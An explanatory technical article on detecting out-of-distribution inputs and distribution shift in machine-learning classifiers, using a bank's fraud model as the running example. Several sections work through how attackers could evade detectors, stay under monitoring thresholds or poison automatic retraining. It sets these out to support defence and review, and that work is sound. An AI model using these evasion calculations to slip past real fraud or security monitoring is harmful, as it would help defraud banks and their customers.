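A network trained on 1,000 classes has to learn many more features than one trained on three, so Li and colleagues ran a second test on networks trained on ImageNet. They collected the internal features of normal and OOD images and trained a linear classifier, the "oracle", to separate them. Real detectors don't have labelled examples of the OOD images they will receive, so they treat the oracle's AUROC as an upper limit for real detectors and the gap between it and 1 as irreducible error. On a hard near-OOD set, that error was still above 5 percent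 for ViT-G/14, a very large network pre-trained on internet-scale data.

"Irreducible" is a little too strong, since the oracle can only draw a flat boundary and a curved one might separate more images. But real detectors did much worse than the oracle. When Li and colleagues used the OOD images to choose which directions in feature space to keep, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. The directions that worked best for one OOD set made detection worse on two others, which supports the third step of the argument.

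They also tested the fourth step on ImageNet, where many photographs show objects from several classes and a network is right to be unsure about them. Confidence-based detectors separated these normal images from out-of-distribution ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The networks were as confident about pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, as about normal images, so detection was close to chance.

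The same thing happened with text. Li and colleagues used a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When they set the detectors to accept 95 percent of normal sentence pairs, the detectors also accepted more than 90 percent of the pairs from two other collections. One of those collections uses the same three labels as the training data, so the model may have answered many of its pairs correctly. The result is therefore good evidence that the detectors couldn't tell the sources apart, but weaker evidence that they let errors through.

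### When detection is possible in theory

A cleverer algorithm might still learn what is unfamiliar from normal data alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, worked out when such an algorithm can exist. They consider a set of possible situations, each with its own normal and OOD distributions. Detection is learnable if one algorithm $A$, trained on $n$ normal examples, satisfies

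$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_h R_D(h)\Big] \le \epsilon(n) \quad \text{for every situation } D$$

where $\epsilon(n)$ falls to zero as $n$ grows. $S$ is the training sample, $R_D$ is the average loss from misclassified normal inputs and missed OOD inputs, and $h$ ranges over the rules that the algorithm may choose from. In words, enough normal data must bring the algorithm close to the best available rule whichever situation it is in.

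If normal and OOD inputs can overlap and every situation is possible, no algorithm meets this standard. Without overlap, detection is learnable for rules computed by fully connected neural networks if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The difficulty is that the gaps between training examples could contain either more normal inputs or OOD inputs, and the training data are consistent with both.

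A computer stores each feature with limited precision, so the bank's inputs are finite in number. But 30 features with 1,000 possible values each allow $10^{90}$ different payments, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that any realistic amount of data would be enough. In the journal version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang, Li and colleagues extend the results to AUROC and give conditions under which detection is learnable. These conditions cover images that differ clearly from the normal ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

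Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They let the amount of data needed vary between situations. OOD detection is then learnable if there is a minimum distance $\tau$ between normal and OOD inputs and the detector's designer knows $\tau$. Disjoint distributions alone are still not enough. The detector accepts an input only if it lies within $\tau$ of a training example, which is nearest-neighbour detection with $k=1$. This rule accepts no OOD inputs and rejects fewer normal inputs as the training set grows.

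The training set may have to grow a great deal. If each of 30 features spans ten times the distance $\tau$, covering the whole space takes more than $10^{30}$ examples. Real payments occupy only a small part of that space, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have such convenient properties. But an attacker has no reason to keep fraudulent payments a distance of $\tau$ from normal ones.

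### Objects that detectors overlook

Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* that the strangest inputs are often not the easiest to catch. The effect is named after an experiment in which people counting basketball passes failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit.

One study tested 40 detectors of unfamiliar inputs on chest X-rays and on photographs of skin and factory parts. In one test, a classifier was trained to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones on photographs without ink marks or colour charts, and the detectors were then tested on photographs that contained them. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 31.5 percent higher for red ink, which resembles the reddish lesions, than for black ink, which doesn't.

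Photographs with red ink might also differ from the others in some way besides the ink, so Anthony and colleagues recoloured colour charts digitally. Most detectors still did worse on colours unlike a lesion's. In another test, they added small squares to X-rays and found that the Mahalanobis detector caught bright squares more easily than dark ones. The classifier had learned to use the heart, which looks bright on an X-ray. When they darkened the hearts in the training images and retrained the classifier, the detector did better on dark squares. This is fairly strong evidence that the features a classifier learns to use affect which strange objects a detector catches.

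On the skin photographs, the average AUROC of detectors based on internal features was 7.1 points lower for dissimilar colours. The difference was 1.5 points for confidence-based detectors, though many of these detectors did poorly on colour charts of any colour.

Anthony and colleagues trace the effect to how distance formulas handle variation. The Mahalanobis formula divides each deviation by the normal spread in that direction. Suppose payment amounts have a standard deviation of £500, payment times have a standard deviation of two hours, and the two are uncorrelated. An amount £1,000 above average then adds 4 to the squared distance, while a time ten hours from average adds 25. Colour varies a lot among normal skin photographs, so even a large change in colour adds little to the score.

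Removing the five directions most sensitive to the artefacts' colour narrowed the gap for several detectors. Finding those directions required labelled examples of out-of-distribution artefacts, although directions found with colour charts also helped with ink. Varying the colours at random during training had mixed results, and the stronger version reduced accuracy by 5.5 points. Overlooking such photographs matters because the classifier's accuracy was 20 points lower on images with purple ink and 9 points lower on images with black ink.

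### Remedies and what they cost

If the trouble is that the classifier has never met OOD inputs, a team can show it some. Outlier exposure adds a second term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{normal}}\big[\mathrm{CE}(f(x), y)\big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\mathrm{CE}(f(x'), u)\big]$$

Here, $f(x)$ is the list of predicted probabilities, $u$ gives every class the same probability, and CE is cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. The second term penalises the model for being confident about an outlier. Li and colleagues trained a classifier of small colour photographs this way. Detection improved on most OOD sets but not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the training outliers. Accuracy on altered images of the known classes fell by over 10 percent. If a bank used foreign payments as outliers, its model might likewise make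 worse predictions for customers on holiday.

Adding a class for "none of these" has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the "none of these" class. The network recognised that bottles and cans were neither keyboards nor porcupines, but it failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are more closely related to the known classes.

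Some teams instead train a separate model to estimate how common each input is among normal data, but a rare input can still be normal. In an example from Li and colleagues, normal values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD values follow an equally wide one centred on 2. A detector that flags the values least common in normal data gets an AUROC of 0.86, even with a perfect estimate of the normal curve. Flagging high values gets 0.92, because very low values are rare but almost never OOD. However, the team needs to know something about the OOD data to know that it should flag high values.

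A more modest approach is to name the shifts that matter and build a detector for those. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe that a model's surroundings limit which inputs it can receive. A car's camera may capture an unknown type of vehicle but won't capture a satellite picture, and fog affects familiar and unfamiliar vehicles alike. Their detector keeps two running averages of internal features, one for inputs it has labelled normal and one for those it has labelled out-of-distribution (OOD), and compares each new input with both.

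On heavily distorted images, detectors that used stored training statistics fell to an AUROC of about 0.5, while this detector beat the established methods by at least 9 points. In the main tests, however, half of every batch was OOD. If only one payment in a thousand is OOD, the second average will be based on very few cases. The detector also learns from unlabelled traffic, so an attacker who sends enough requests might be able to shift the averages.

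Other shifts don't need to be detected. Li and colleagues point out that designers want an image classifier to give the same answer when an object moves or the picture is noisy, so using its output to detect such changes works against the design. Similarly, the bank wants its model to handle Christmas shopping correctly without flagging it as unfamiliar. The bank could list the shifts it expects, then test accuracy on those the model should handle and detection on those it should refuse. The list might still omit a new type of scam.

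### Inputs that an attacker shapes

A detector can be attacked in two directions. Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, define both in terms of a small change $\delta$ to an input. For a detector that flags scores of $\lambda$ or more, the attacker wants

$$S(x+\delta) < \lambda \ \text{ for an OOD input } x, \qquad \text{or} \qquad S(x+\delta) \ge \lambda \ \text{ for a normal input } x$$

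with $\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon$, so that the change stays below a set size. One attack makes an OOD input look normal, and the other makes a normal input look OOD. The second can be useful to a thief too. If the bank's staff can read 200 alerts a day, a few thousand odd-looking £1 payments would bury the alert that mattered.

Both attacks target the detector, whereas an ordinary adversarial example targets the classifier and need not be OOD. A thief who learns that the model blocks a £900 purchase at midnight can instead spend £60 at lunchtime in the cardholder's usual supermarket. The training data contain thousands of honest payments like that one, so a perfect OOD detector would correctly accept it even though it is fraudulent.

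A confidence-based detector can help the attacker, because a disguise that makes the classifier more confident that a payment is honest also makes the detector less likely to flag it. Suppose a disguise lowers the fraud probability from 0.30 to 0.001. The model's confidence in its top class, "honest", rises from 0.70 to 0.999, so MSP rates the disguised payment as more familiar than the original.

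### Smoothing the detector's score

*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) measures how badly detectors fail under direct attack, using a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and six sets of out-of-distribution (OOD) images. The attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), calculates how the detector's score depends on each pixel, changes every pixel slightly to make the image look more normal, and trims any change that exceeds a set limit. It repeats these steps 40 times. The attack needs the model's weights, although a thief could also prepare it offline on a copied model.

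At the largest limit, 8/255, the attacker could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which people usually don't notice. The table shows AUROC when the attacker alters OOD images to look normal. ROSS is the defence that Stoica and colleagues propose.

| Detector | Limit 2/255 | Limit 4/255 | Limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Energy | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
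| ROSS with MSP | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| ROSS with energy | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.51 |

At 8/255, MSP ranked the normal image as more familiar than the altered OOD image in only 3.76 percent of pairs, which is far worse than guessing. ROSS raises this figure to 52.65 percent, which is close to guessing. With its threshold set to accept 95 percent of normal images, ROSS would still accept 90 percent of the altered OOD images.

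ROSS starts with median smoothing. It makes 25 copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, scores them all and takes the median. An attacker usually tunes a change to one exact input, and the noise spoils some of that tuning. A few extreme scores don't affect the median, so the attacker has to shift about half of the 25 scores to move it much.

ROSS then adds a bonus for stable scores, because OOD images tend to react more strongly to noise. With high scores meaning familiar, the formula is

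$$S_{\text{ROSS}} = \min(S_{95}, S_{\text{med}}) + \max(0,\, S_{\text{med}} - S_{95})\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\sigma_{\text{med}}}\right)$$

Here $S_{\text{med}}$ is the median score, $\sigma_{\text{med}}$ is the median distance of the 25 scores from that median, and $S_{95}$ is the value that 95 percent of normal inputs exceed. In this formula $\lambda$ is the size of the bonus, not a threshold, and Stoica and colleagues set it to 0.05. For an input with a median of 0.90 when $S_{95}$ is 0.60, the final score is 0.60 + 0.30 × 6 = 2.40 if $\sigma_{\text{med}}$ is 0.01, but only 1.05 if $\sigma_{\text{med}}$ is 0.10. The 52.65 percent therefore comes from both smoothing and the bonus.

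More noise gives more protection but hides real differences between images. The next table shows AUROC for ROSS with another confidence-based score, GEN.

| Noise (standard deviation) | No attack | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

At the highest noise level, the attack made little difference because the detector was already poor without it. On CIFAR-100, every version of ROSS fell below 0.5 at 8/255.

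The attacks behind both tables target the original score, such as MSP, and ignore the smoothing. An attacker who knows about ROSS would target the smoothed score. Stoica and colleagues tested this only on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 4/255, by averaging the attack's calculations over five noisy copies, a method called expectation over transformation. This attack was weaker than the simple one, leaving the detector's AUROC about 3 points higher. They explain that the noise makes the attacker's calculations less precise, and add that attacks without access to the weights couldn't reliably fool ROSS within the 8/255 limit.

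That is weak evidence. An attacker who knows the defence can still use the simple attack, so knowing more should never lead to a worse result. When it does, the informed attack probably needed better tuning. The figures in the tables may therefore overstate how well ROSS performs.

### Training on attacked inputs

Adversarial training changes the classifier itself by attacking the current model at each training step and adjusting the weights so that the model classifies the attacked inputs correctly. The standard version protects only the choice of class. In a two-dimensional example, Lyons Keenan and colleagues showed that training on attacked points of one kind, either normal or out-of-distribution, left the detector open to attacks on the other kind. Only the model trained on both kinds withstood both attacks.

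Their method, HALO, attacks both normal images and outliers during training. They compared it with six others on the same classes and OOD sets as the ROSS study, with a limit of 8/255. The table gives average AUROC over the six OOD sets for four of the methods. TRADES is a form of standard adversarial training, and ATOM attacks only the outliers.

| Method | No attack | Normal made to look OOD | OOD made to look normal | Both at once |
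|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| ATOM | 0.97 | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| TRADES | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| HALO | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

Someone who tested only on accidental shift would choose outlier exposure or ATOM. Outlier exposure loses nearly all its value under either attack, and ATOM does when the attacker alters normal images. HALO's 0.80 is well above the 0.53 that ROSS reaches with MSP against the same kind of attack, but HALO requires a collection of outliers and retraining, which may be impossible for a bank that bought a finished model. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also note that adversarial training is known to reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

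### An attack test for the bank

A reviewer shouldn't accept a detector's score on accidental shift as evidence that it can stop an adversary. The image results also don't apply directly to payments. A thief isn't limited to changes of 3 percent and can cut an amount by 90 percent, wait two days or pick another shop, but can't change the age of the account. Random noise is also hard to apply to payments, since some fields, such as the currency code, have no intermediate values.

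The bank should therefore first list which of the 30 features a thief can change, how far, and how much money or effort each change would take. It can then search for permitted changes that would get known frauds the system now stops past both the fraud threshold and the detector. This search should use everything a well-informed attacker might know, including any smoothing. A second search should look for easy ways to trigger false alarms. Both searches need to use the thresholds set in the deployed system.

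If the search gets 300 of 1,000 frauds through, a real attacker could do at least as well with the same knowledge. If it gets none through, the detector may be strong or the search may have been weak, so the reviewer should ask who designed the search and how long they spent trying to beat the detector.

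## Detecting a change in the whole stream of inputs

A day's payments can be abnormal as a group even if each one is ordinary. Suppose gift-card purchases make up 3 percent of the bank's payments on most days and 9 percent today. A detector that scores one input at a time will pass all of these purchases, because the training data contain plenty like them. The bank has to compare today's payments with a reference batch from a period it trusts to find the change.

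Batches also make weak scores useful. The detector with a 5 percent false-alarm rate raised 50,750 alerts a day, far too many to read, but on a day with no OOD payments it would raise about 50,000. If payments were independent of each other, the daily total would have a standard deviation of only about 220, so the 750 extra alerts would be easy to detect. Real totals vary more, because payments on a Saturday or a payday differ from those on a Tuesday, and this variation complicates every test below.

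### What can change

Let $x$ be an input and $y$ its correct answer. The probability of seeing both together is $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, and either factor can change.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs $p(x)$ changes, but any given input is as likely to be fraudulent as before. Christmas shopping is an example if a £300 toy order at ten in the evening is as likely to be fraudulent in December as in June.

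In label shift, the classes become more or less frequent but each class looks the same as before. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, show how to estimate the new frequencies from the model's own predictions. With two classes, the estimate needs only the detection rate $d$, the false-alarm rate $f$ and the share $r$ of payments that the model flags:

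$$\pi = \frac{r - f}{d - f}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of payments that are fraudulent. At the bank's threshold of 0.02, $d$ is 0.80 and $f$ is 0.01. If the model flags 12,370 payments in a day instead of the usual 10,790, the formula gives $\pi = 0.00237/0.79 = 0.003$, so fraud has tripled. This conclusion assumes that $d$ and $f$ have not changed. A sales promotion that raised the false-alarm rate from 1 to 1.16 percent would produce the same total with no extra fraud.

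In concept drift, $p(y \mid x)$ changes, so the same input now has a different correct answer. Suppose 30,000 customers a day buy gift cards from their usual phones, and ten of those purchases are scams. A month later, the number of purchases, their amounts and their times are the same, but 300 are scams. All 30 features have the same distribution as before, and so do the model's answers, since it computes them from the features. A test that uses only inputs and answers would raise an alarm equally often in both months, however much data it had. Detecting the change requires labels, which the bank gets weeks later, when cardholders dispute payments.

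Real scams usually change the inputs a little as well, so monitoring inputs is still worthwhile. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) defines concept drift as above, but many malware studies use the term for any growing difference between training data and current data.

### Tests that compare two batches

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test examines one feature at a time. For every value $z$, it computes the share of payments at or below $z$ in the reference batch, $F_p(z)$, and in the new batch, $F_q(z)$. The test statistic is the widest gap:

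$$Z = \sup_z |F_p(z) - F_q(z)|$$

If 40 percent of reference payments and 43 percent of new ones are for £20 or less, and no other amount gives a wider gap, $Z$ is 0.03.

Thirty independent tests at the 5 percent level would give at least one false alarm 79 percent of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each feature is tested at 0.05/30, or about 0.17 percent. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5 percent, whether or not the features are related.

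Separate tests miss a change that affects only combinations of features. Large payments might move from old accounts to new ones, for instance, while the overall mix of amounts and of account ages stays the same. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole inputs instead. It uses a similarity function $\kappa$ that is 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 for distant ones. With $m$ reference inputs $x_i$ and $n$ new inputs $x'_j$, the estimate is

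$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{m^2-m}\sum_{i \ne j}\kappa(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{n^2-n}\sum_{i \ne j}\kappa(x'_i,x'_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}\kappa(x_i,x'_j)$$

If two inputs from the same batch have an average similarity of 0.8 and two from different batches have an average of 0.5, the measure is 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.6. If all the averages are 0.8, it is zero. To judge whether a value is high, the software repeatedly shuffles the inputs between the batches, recomputes the measure and compares the results with the original value. This takes a lot of computation because there are so many pairs. Two batches of a million payments each give a trillion pairs between the batches, not counting the pairs within each batch.

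Another approach is to train a second model, a domain classifier, to tell old data from new. The team trains it on half of each batch and tests it on the other half. If nothing has changed, the classifier should be right about half the time. On 1,000 held-out payments, an accuracy of about 53 percent would be significant at the 5 percent level. The team must first remove dates and serial numbers, because the classifier could use them to tell the batches apart even without any real change. The team can also use the classifier to rank the payments most typical of the new data.

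Testing the deployed model's outputs takes the least work. The bank can run a single KS test on the fraud probabilities, so it doesn't need to correct for testing many features. If the bank could see only the decisions, it could use a chi-squared test to compare how often each one occurs.

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared these options and is still a good starting point. The experiments used handwritten digits and small colour photographs, and altered the test images in many ways, including adding noise, rotating or shifting the pictures, removing some images of one class, and attacking the classifier. Each alteration affected 10, 50 or 100 percent of the images. The table gives the share of these shifts that each test detected at the 5 percent level.

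| Test | 100 new images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS on raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| KS on the model's class probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Chi-squared on predicted classes | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Domain classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| MMD on raw pixels | 28% | 55% | – |
| MMD on compressed images | 43% | 61% | – |

The class probabilities, which the operator already has, did best. Keeping only the predicted class lost much of the signal. The domain classifier did poorly with few images because it needs half of them for training. There is no result for MMD with 10,000 images because of the computation it requires.

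When only 10 percent of the images had changed, the test on class probabilities detected 25 percent of shifts with 100 images and 66 percent with 10,000. Rabanser and colleagues suggest scoring inputs individually when so few have changed. With 10,000 images, the same test detected 90 percent of the shifts made of adversarial examples, but that attack targeted the classifier and wasn't designed to keep the batch looking normal. The researchers say their approach isn't a defence against a worst-case attacker, who can change the inputs while keeping the tested quantities fixed.

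### Large batches and small attacks

The bank has far more data than these experiments, and the KS test then becomes too sensitive. For large batches, the corrected test raises an alarm when

$$Z > \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{2K}{\alpha}}\;\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}}$$

With $K = 30$ features, a level $\alpha$ of 0.05 and a million payments on each side, this threshold is 1.883 × 0.001414 = 0.0027, so a gap of 0.27 percentage points sets off the alarm. A rise from 40 to 40.3 percent in the share of payments under £20 would be enough, and changes of that size probably happen every day. They are statistically significant, but nobody needs to act on them.

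The bank should therefore require a minimum gap as well as statistical significance. It can choose the minimum by computing the same gaps between past days it knows were harmless, such as each Tuesday and the Tuesday before. If those gaps never exceeded 2 percentage points, it might investigate gaps of 3 or more. It could set a lower minimum for features that strongly affect the fraud probability.

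These checks won't detect an attacker who needs few requests. Fifty crafted requests in a million can move a cumulative distribution by at most 0.005 percentage points, about a fiftieth of the shift the test can detect. If the alarm is set to go off only at a gap of at least 3 points, a thief could send nearly 30,000 similar requests a day without triggering it.

Testing each caller separately helps when an attack makes up a large share of that caller's traffic. Suppose the bank has 300 partner shops and tests 30 features for each. The resulting 9,000 tests require a stricter correction for multiple testing. If a shop sends 200 payments a day and these are compared with a very large reference batch, the alarm threshold is a gap of about 18 percentage points. Fifty crafted requests would be a quarter of that shop's traffic and could produce a gap of up to 25 points. For a shop that sends 2,000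 payments a day, the threshold is 5.7 points, but the same fifty requests could shift the distribution by at most 2.5. Small attacks hidden in a busy caller's traffic have to be handled with single-input scores and query limits.

### Monitoring without a fixed end

A batch test at the 5 percent level gives a false alarm on one harmless day in twenty. If the bank tests daily and the results are independent, it will more likely than not have a false alarm within two weeks. Testing every hour makes false alarms more frequent. Sequential tests let the bank check as often as it likes without this problem, and conformal martingales are the type that researchers have developed most in 2025 and 2026.

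Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, explain the method as a betting game:

1. Give each new input a strangeness score, and compute its p-value, the share of scores in the reference data that are at least as high. If nothing has changed, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Start with a wealth of $M_0 = 1$. Before each input arrives, choose a bet $\epsilon_t$ using only past p-values.
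3. When the p-value arrives, update the wealth: $M_t = M_{t-1}\,\big(1 + \epsilon_t(p_t - 0.5)\big)$.
4. Raise an alarm when the wealth reaches a chosen level $c$.

With $\epsilon_t = -1$, the software bets on low p-values. A p-value of 0.2 multiplies the wealth by 1.3 and a p-value of 0.8 multiplies it by 0.7. As long as nothing has changed, the average factor is 1 whatever the strategy, and a theorem known as Ville's inequality then guarantees that

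$$P(M_t \ge c \text{ at any time}) \le 1/c$$

For a 5 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm, the bank sets $c$ at 20. Twelve p-values of 0.2 in a row would then trigger an alarm, since $1.3^{12}$ is about 23.

Traditional conformal test martingales add every new input to the reference data, so after a change the new inputs gradually become the norm and the evidence of the change fades. An attacker could exploit this by slowly increasing an unusual type of request. *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reference data fixed. But a fixed sample never matches the true distribution exactly, and treating the mismatch as evidence of a change would produce false alarms. The method therefore slightly reduces the evidence it counts from each input to allow for this possible error.

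During a long period without change, every bet loses a little wealth, and the monitor has to win it back after a change, which delays the alarm. In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) instead divide the initial wealth among many bettors that start at different times, so a bettor that starts just after the change has no losses to win back. They tested this on photographs, using 1,000 reference images and the classifier's uncertainty as the score. After 8,000 clean images, they switched to heavily corrupted ones. Their monitor needed a median of 51 corrupted images to raise an alarm, compared with 245 for the method of Shaer and colleagues.

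These results come from shifts that affect every input after the change. The size of the tax limits how well the monitor can detect shifts that affect fewer inputs. For $n$ reference inputs, a standard bound on the error is $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$, where $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. With 100,000 reference payments and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 0.0043. A fixed bet gains on average only if the average p-value moves by more than that. An attacker could therefore send more than 8,000 crafted requests in a million, all with the most extreme possible p-value, without giving the monitor a fixed bet that gains on average. The chance that the bound fails also adds to the false-alarm rate, so setting both to 5 percent allows a total of nearly 10 percent.

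Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, avoid the tax by calculating the exact probability of each possible rank for the next input, given the earlier ranks. A bet on whether ranks are high or low on average misses a change that pushes inputs towards both extremes. For example, if a gang testing stolen cards made equal numbers of £1 and £900 payments, the average rank of the amounts might barely move. Kuang and Xia therefore add a bet on each rank's distance from the middle and divide the wealth between the two bets. Their method detects symmetric shifts that the method of Shaer and colleagues almost never caught within the test period. But they also prove that, for a fixed amount of reference data, no method that works for every distribution can exceed a certain detection rate.

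Engineers can use two such tests from the open-source library MAPIE, described in its *Online martingale exchangeability tests for a deployed classifier*. One is robust but reacts mainly to p-values that shift in one direction. The other detects a wider range of changes after a warm-up period.

The guarantee on false alarms holds only if ordinary payments keep following one distribution. Payments have daily and weekly cycles, so a monitor that compares Saturday night with the weekly average will raise an alarm even when there is no attack. The bank would need separate reference data for different hours and days. It would probably also have to sample its traffic, because the running time of Liu and colleagues' method grows slightly faster than the square of the number of inputs.

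### Input changes and lost accuracy

An alarm from any of these tests means that the inputs have changed, but the model may be as accurate as before. Rabanser and colleagues divided photographs of rotating objects by camera angle, and their tests correctly detected the difference. The tests even raised an alarm on the standard split of the handwritten digits into training and test images, where the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. Neither difference harmed the classifier's accuracy.

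Prinster and colleagues found the same with a survey of medical spending. After the 500th test case, they changed the mix of respondents in a way that made the model's predictions, if anything, more reliable. A standard martingale still raised an alarm, but their own system, WATCH, did not, because it adjusts for mild changes in the inputs. WATCH runs one monitor on the inputs alone and another on the model's errors. An alarm from both suggests inputs too unusual to adjust for, while an alarm from the error monitor alone suggests concept drift. On three datasets, WATCH detected harmful concept drift after an average of 116 to 190 labelled cases, compared with 537 to 803 for tracking the error rate directly. The error monitor needs correct answers, though, so the bank could start counting labelled cases only when disputes came in.

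Estimating the accuracy itself without labels would be more useful. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods for this on 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets that differ from the models' training data. Most of the methods use the model's confidence or other properties of its answers. For each dataset, *ODP-Bench* measured how well a method's scores ranked the models by true accuracy, and counted the method as effective if the rank correlation was above 0.7.

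Nine of the ten methods were effective on small photographs with artificial damage such as blur and noise, the kind of data that earlier studies had mostly used. None was effective on either of two sets of wildlife photographs from new camera locations. On chest X-rays from a group of patients on whom models do badly, only one was effective, and several ranked the worse models above the better ones. Yu and colleagues attribute such failures to models being confident when they are wrong. In one set of portraits, most blond people in the training data were women, so the models were confident that blond men were not blond. A fraud model could similarly be confident that a gift-card scam is a legitimate transaction.

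This evidence is indirect because the benchmark compares models on one dataset instead of following one model over time, and it contains images and text but no tables of payments. Still, if methods designed to predict accuracy fail this often, a simple test for changed inputs is unlikely to do better.

### Malware detection, where attackers cause drift

The longest record of drift caused by attackers comes from classifiers that label phone apps as harmless or malicious. Malware authors study which apps get blocked and change their own in response, much as fraudsters change their payments.

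For years, published tests of malware classifiers gave F1 scores of up to 0.99. (F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.) *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) showed that two faults in the tests inflated these scores. Researchers mixed old and new apps at random, so classifiers learned from malware newer than apps they were tested on. The tests also used unrealistic proportions of malware.

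In *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) repeated the work with 259,230 Android apps, about a tenth of them malicious. They trained on apps from 2014 and tested month by month on apps from 2015 to 2018. With the faults removed, performance was up to 50 percent lower. Some of the decline is unrelated to attackers, because harmless apps also change as developers add features. Similarly, if the bank tested its fraud model on a random sample of the year's payments, its 80 percent detection rate may be too high. In that case, the bank should train on earlier months and report each later month separately.

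One remedy is to withhold doubtful predictions. Transcend and its successor, described in *Transcending Transcend* (2020), compare a new app with known examples of the class the classifier chose, and reject the prediction if the app fits badly. CADE trains a network to place apps of the same class close together and apps of different classes far apart. It treats an app far from every class as drifting, and explains the result in terms of distance. *Combating Concept Drift with Explanatory Detection and Adaptation for Android Malware Classification* (2024) builds on this approach and also trains the network to recognise malicious behaviours, which gives analysts a more direct explanation.

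These systems usually send drifting samples to analysts, whose labels are used in the next round of training. Analysts have little time. *DRMD* (2025) cites estimates of up to 10,000 new apps a day in Google's store and about 80 manual reviews a day at an average company. *SEED* (2026) therefore tries to adapt the classifier with labels for only part of the data.

Using a model's confidence to choose which samples to label is risky. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) found in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification* that classifiers designed to adapt to drift can show high accuracy while their confidence scores are unreliable. Analysts then spend their time on uninformative samples, and serious errors get past the rejection step.

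Recent benchmarks suggest that the problem is still unsolved. *LAMDA* (2025) covers more than a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025 and finds that standard classifiers still get worse over time. *McNdroid* (2026), which also spans 12 years, reports that long-term changes in malware are difficult even for methods designed to adapt.

### After an alarm

The team should first find out which feature changed and who sent the payments. It can rank the features by their KS gap, then leave out one caller at a time to see whose removal closes the gap. If one shop accounts for the whole gap, the cause may be a software update that sends amounts in pence, and a phone call to the shop may confirm this. If the model's answers changed but its inputs did not, someone may have altered the model.

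The next step is to get correct answers for some of the payments. Rabanser and colleagues recommend labelling the inputs that a domain classifier ranks as most typical of the new data, and comparing the model's accuracy on them with its usual accuracy. In their tests, this meant labelling between one in 1,000 and one in 100 of the inputs. Fraud is harder to check because it is rare. At the usual rate, a random sample of 400 payments would contain fewer than one fraud on average, so the bank should take most of its sample from the group that changed. For example, it could phone 200 gift-card buyers. If 20 had been scammed and the model had flagged only two of those 20 payments, the bank would know it had a problem weeks before the disputes arrived. It should still label some payments at random, in case the ranking selects the wrong ones.

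Meanwhile, the bank needs a fallback for the affected payments. It could ask for confirmation of every gift-card purchase above £100, or send one shop's requests to staff. The fallback should cover as few payments as possible. If any alarm switched off the model for everyone, a criminal could trigger an alarm on purpose and then exploit the cruder rules that replaced the model.

Automatic retraining is the most dangerous response, because the data that caused the alarm may come from an attacker. Kan and colleagues found that malware classifiers need regular retraining, and fraud models probably do too. But suppose a gang opens several hundred accounts and makes thousands of small payments between them in an unusual pattern. Nobody disputes the payments, because the gang owns the accounts, so the bank records them all as honest. A model retrained on those records learns to treat the pattern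 as safe, and the gang can then use it with stolen cards. *Learn to Adapt* (2022) treats such poisoning as a threat to drift detectors too, and measures how much accuracy its own detector loses as poisoned samples enter the data.

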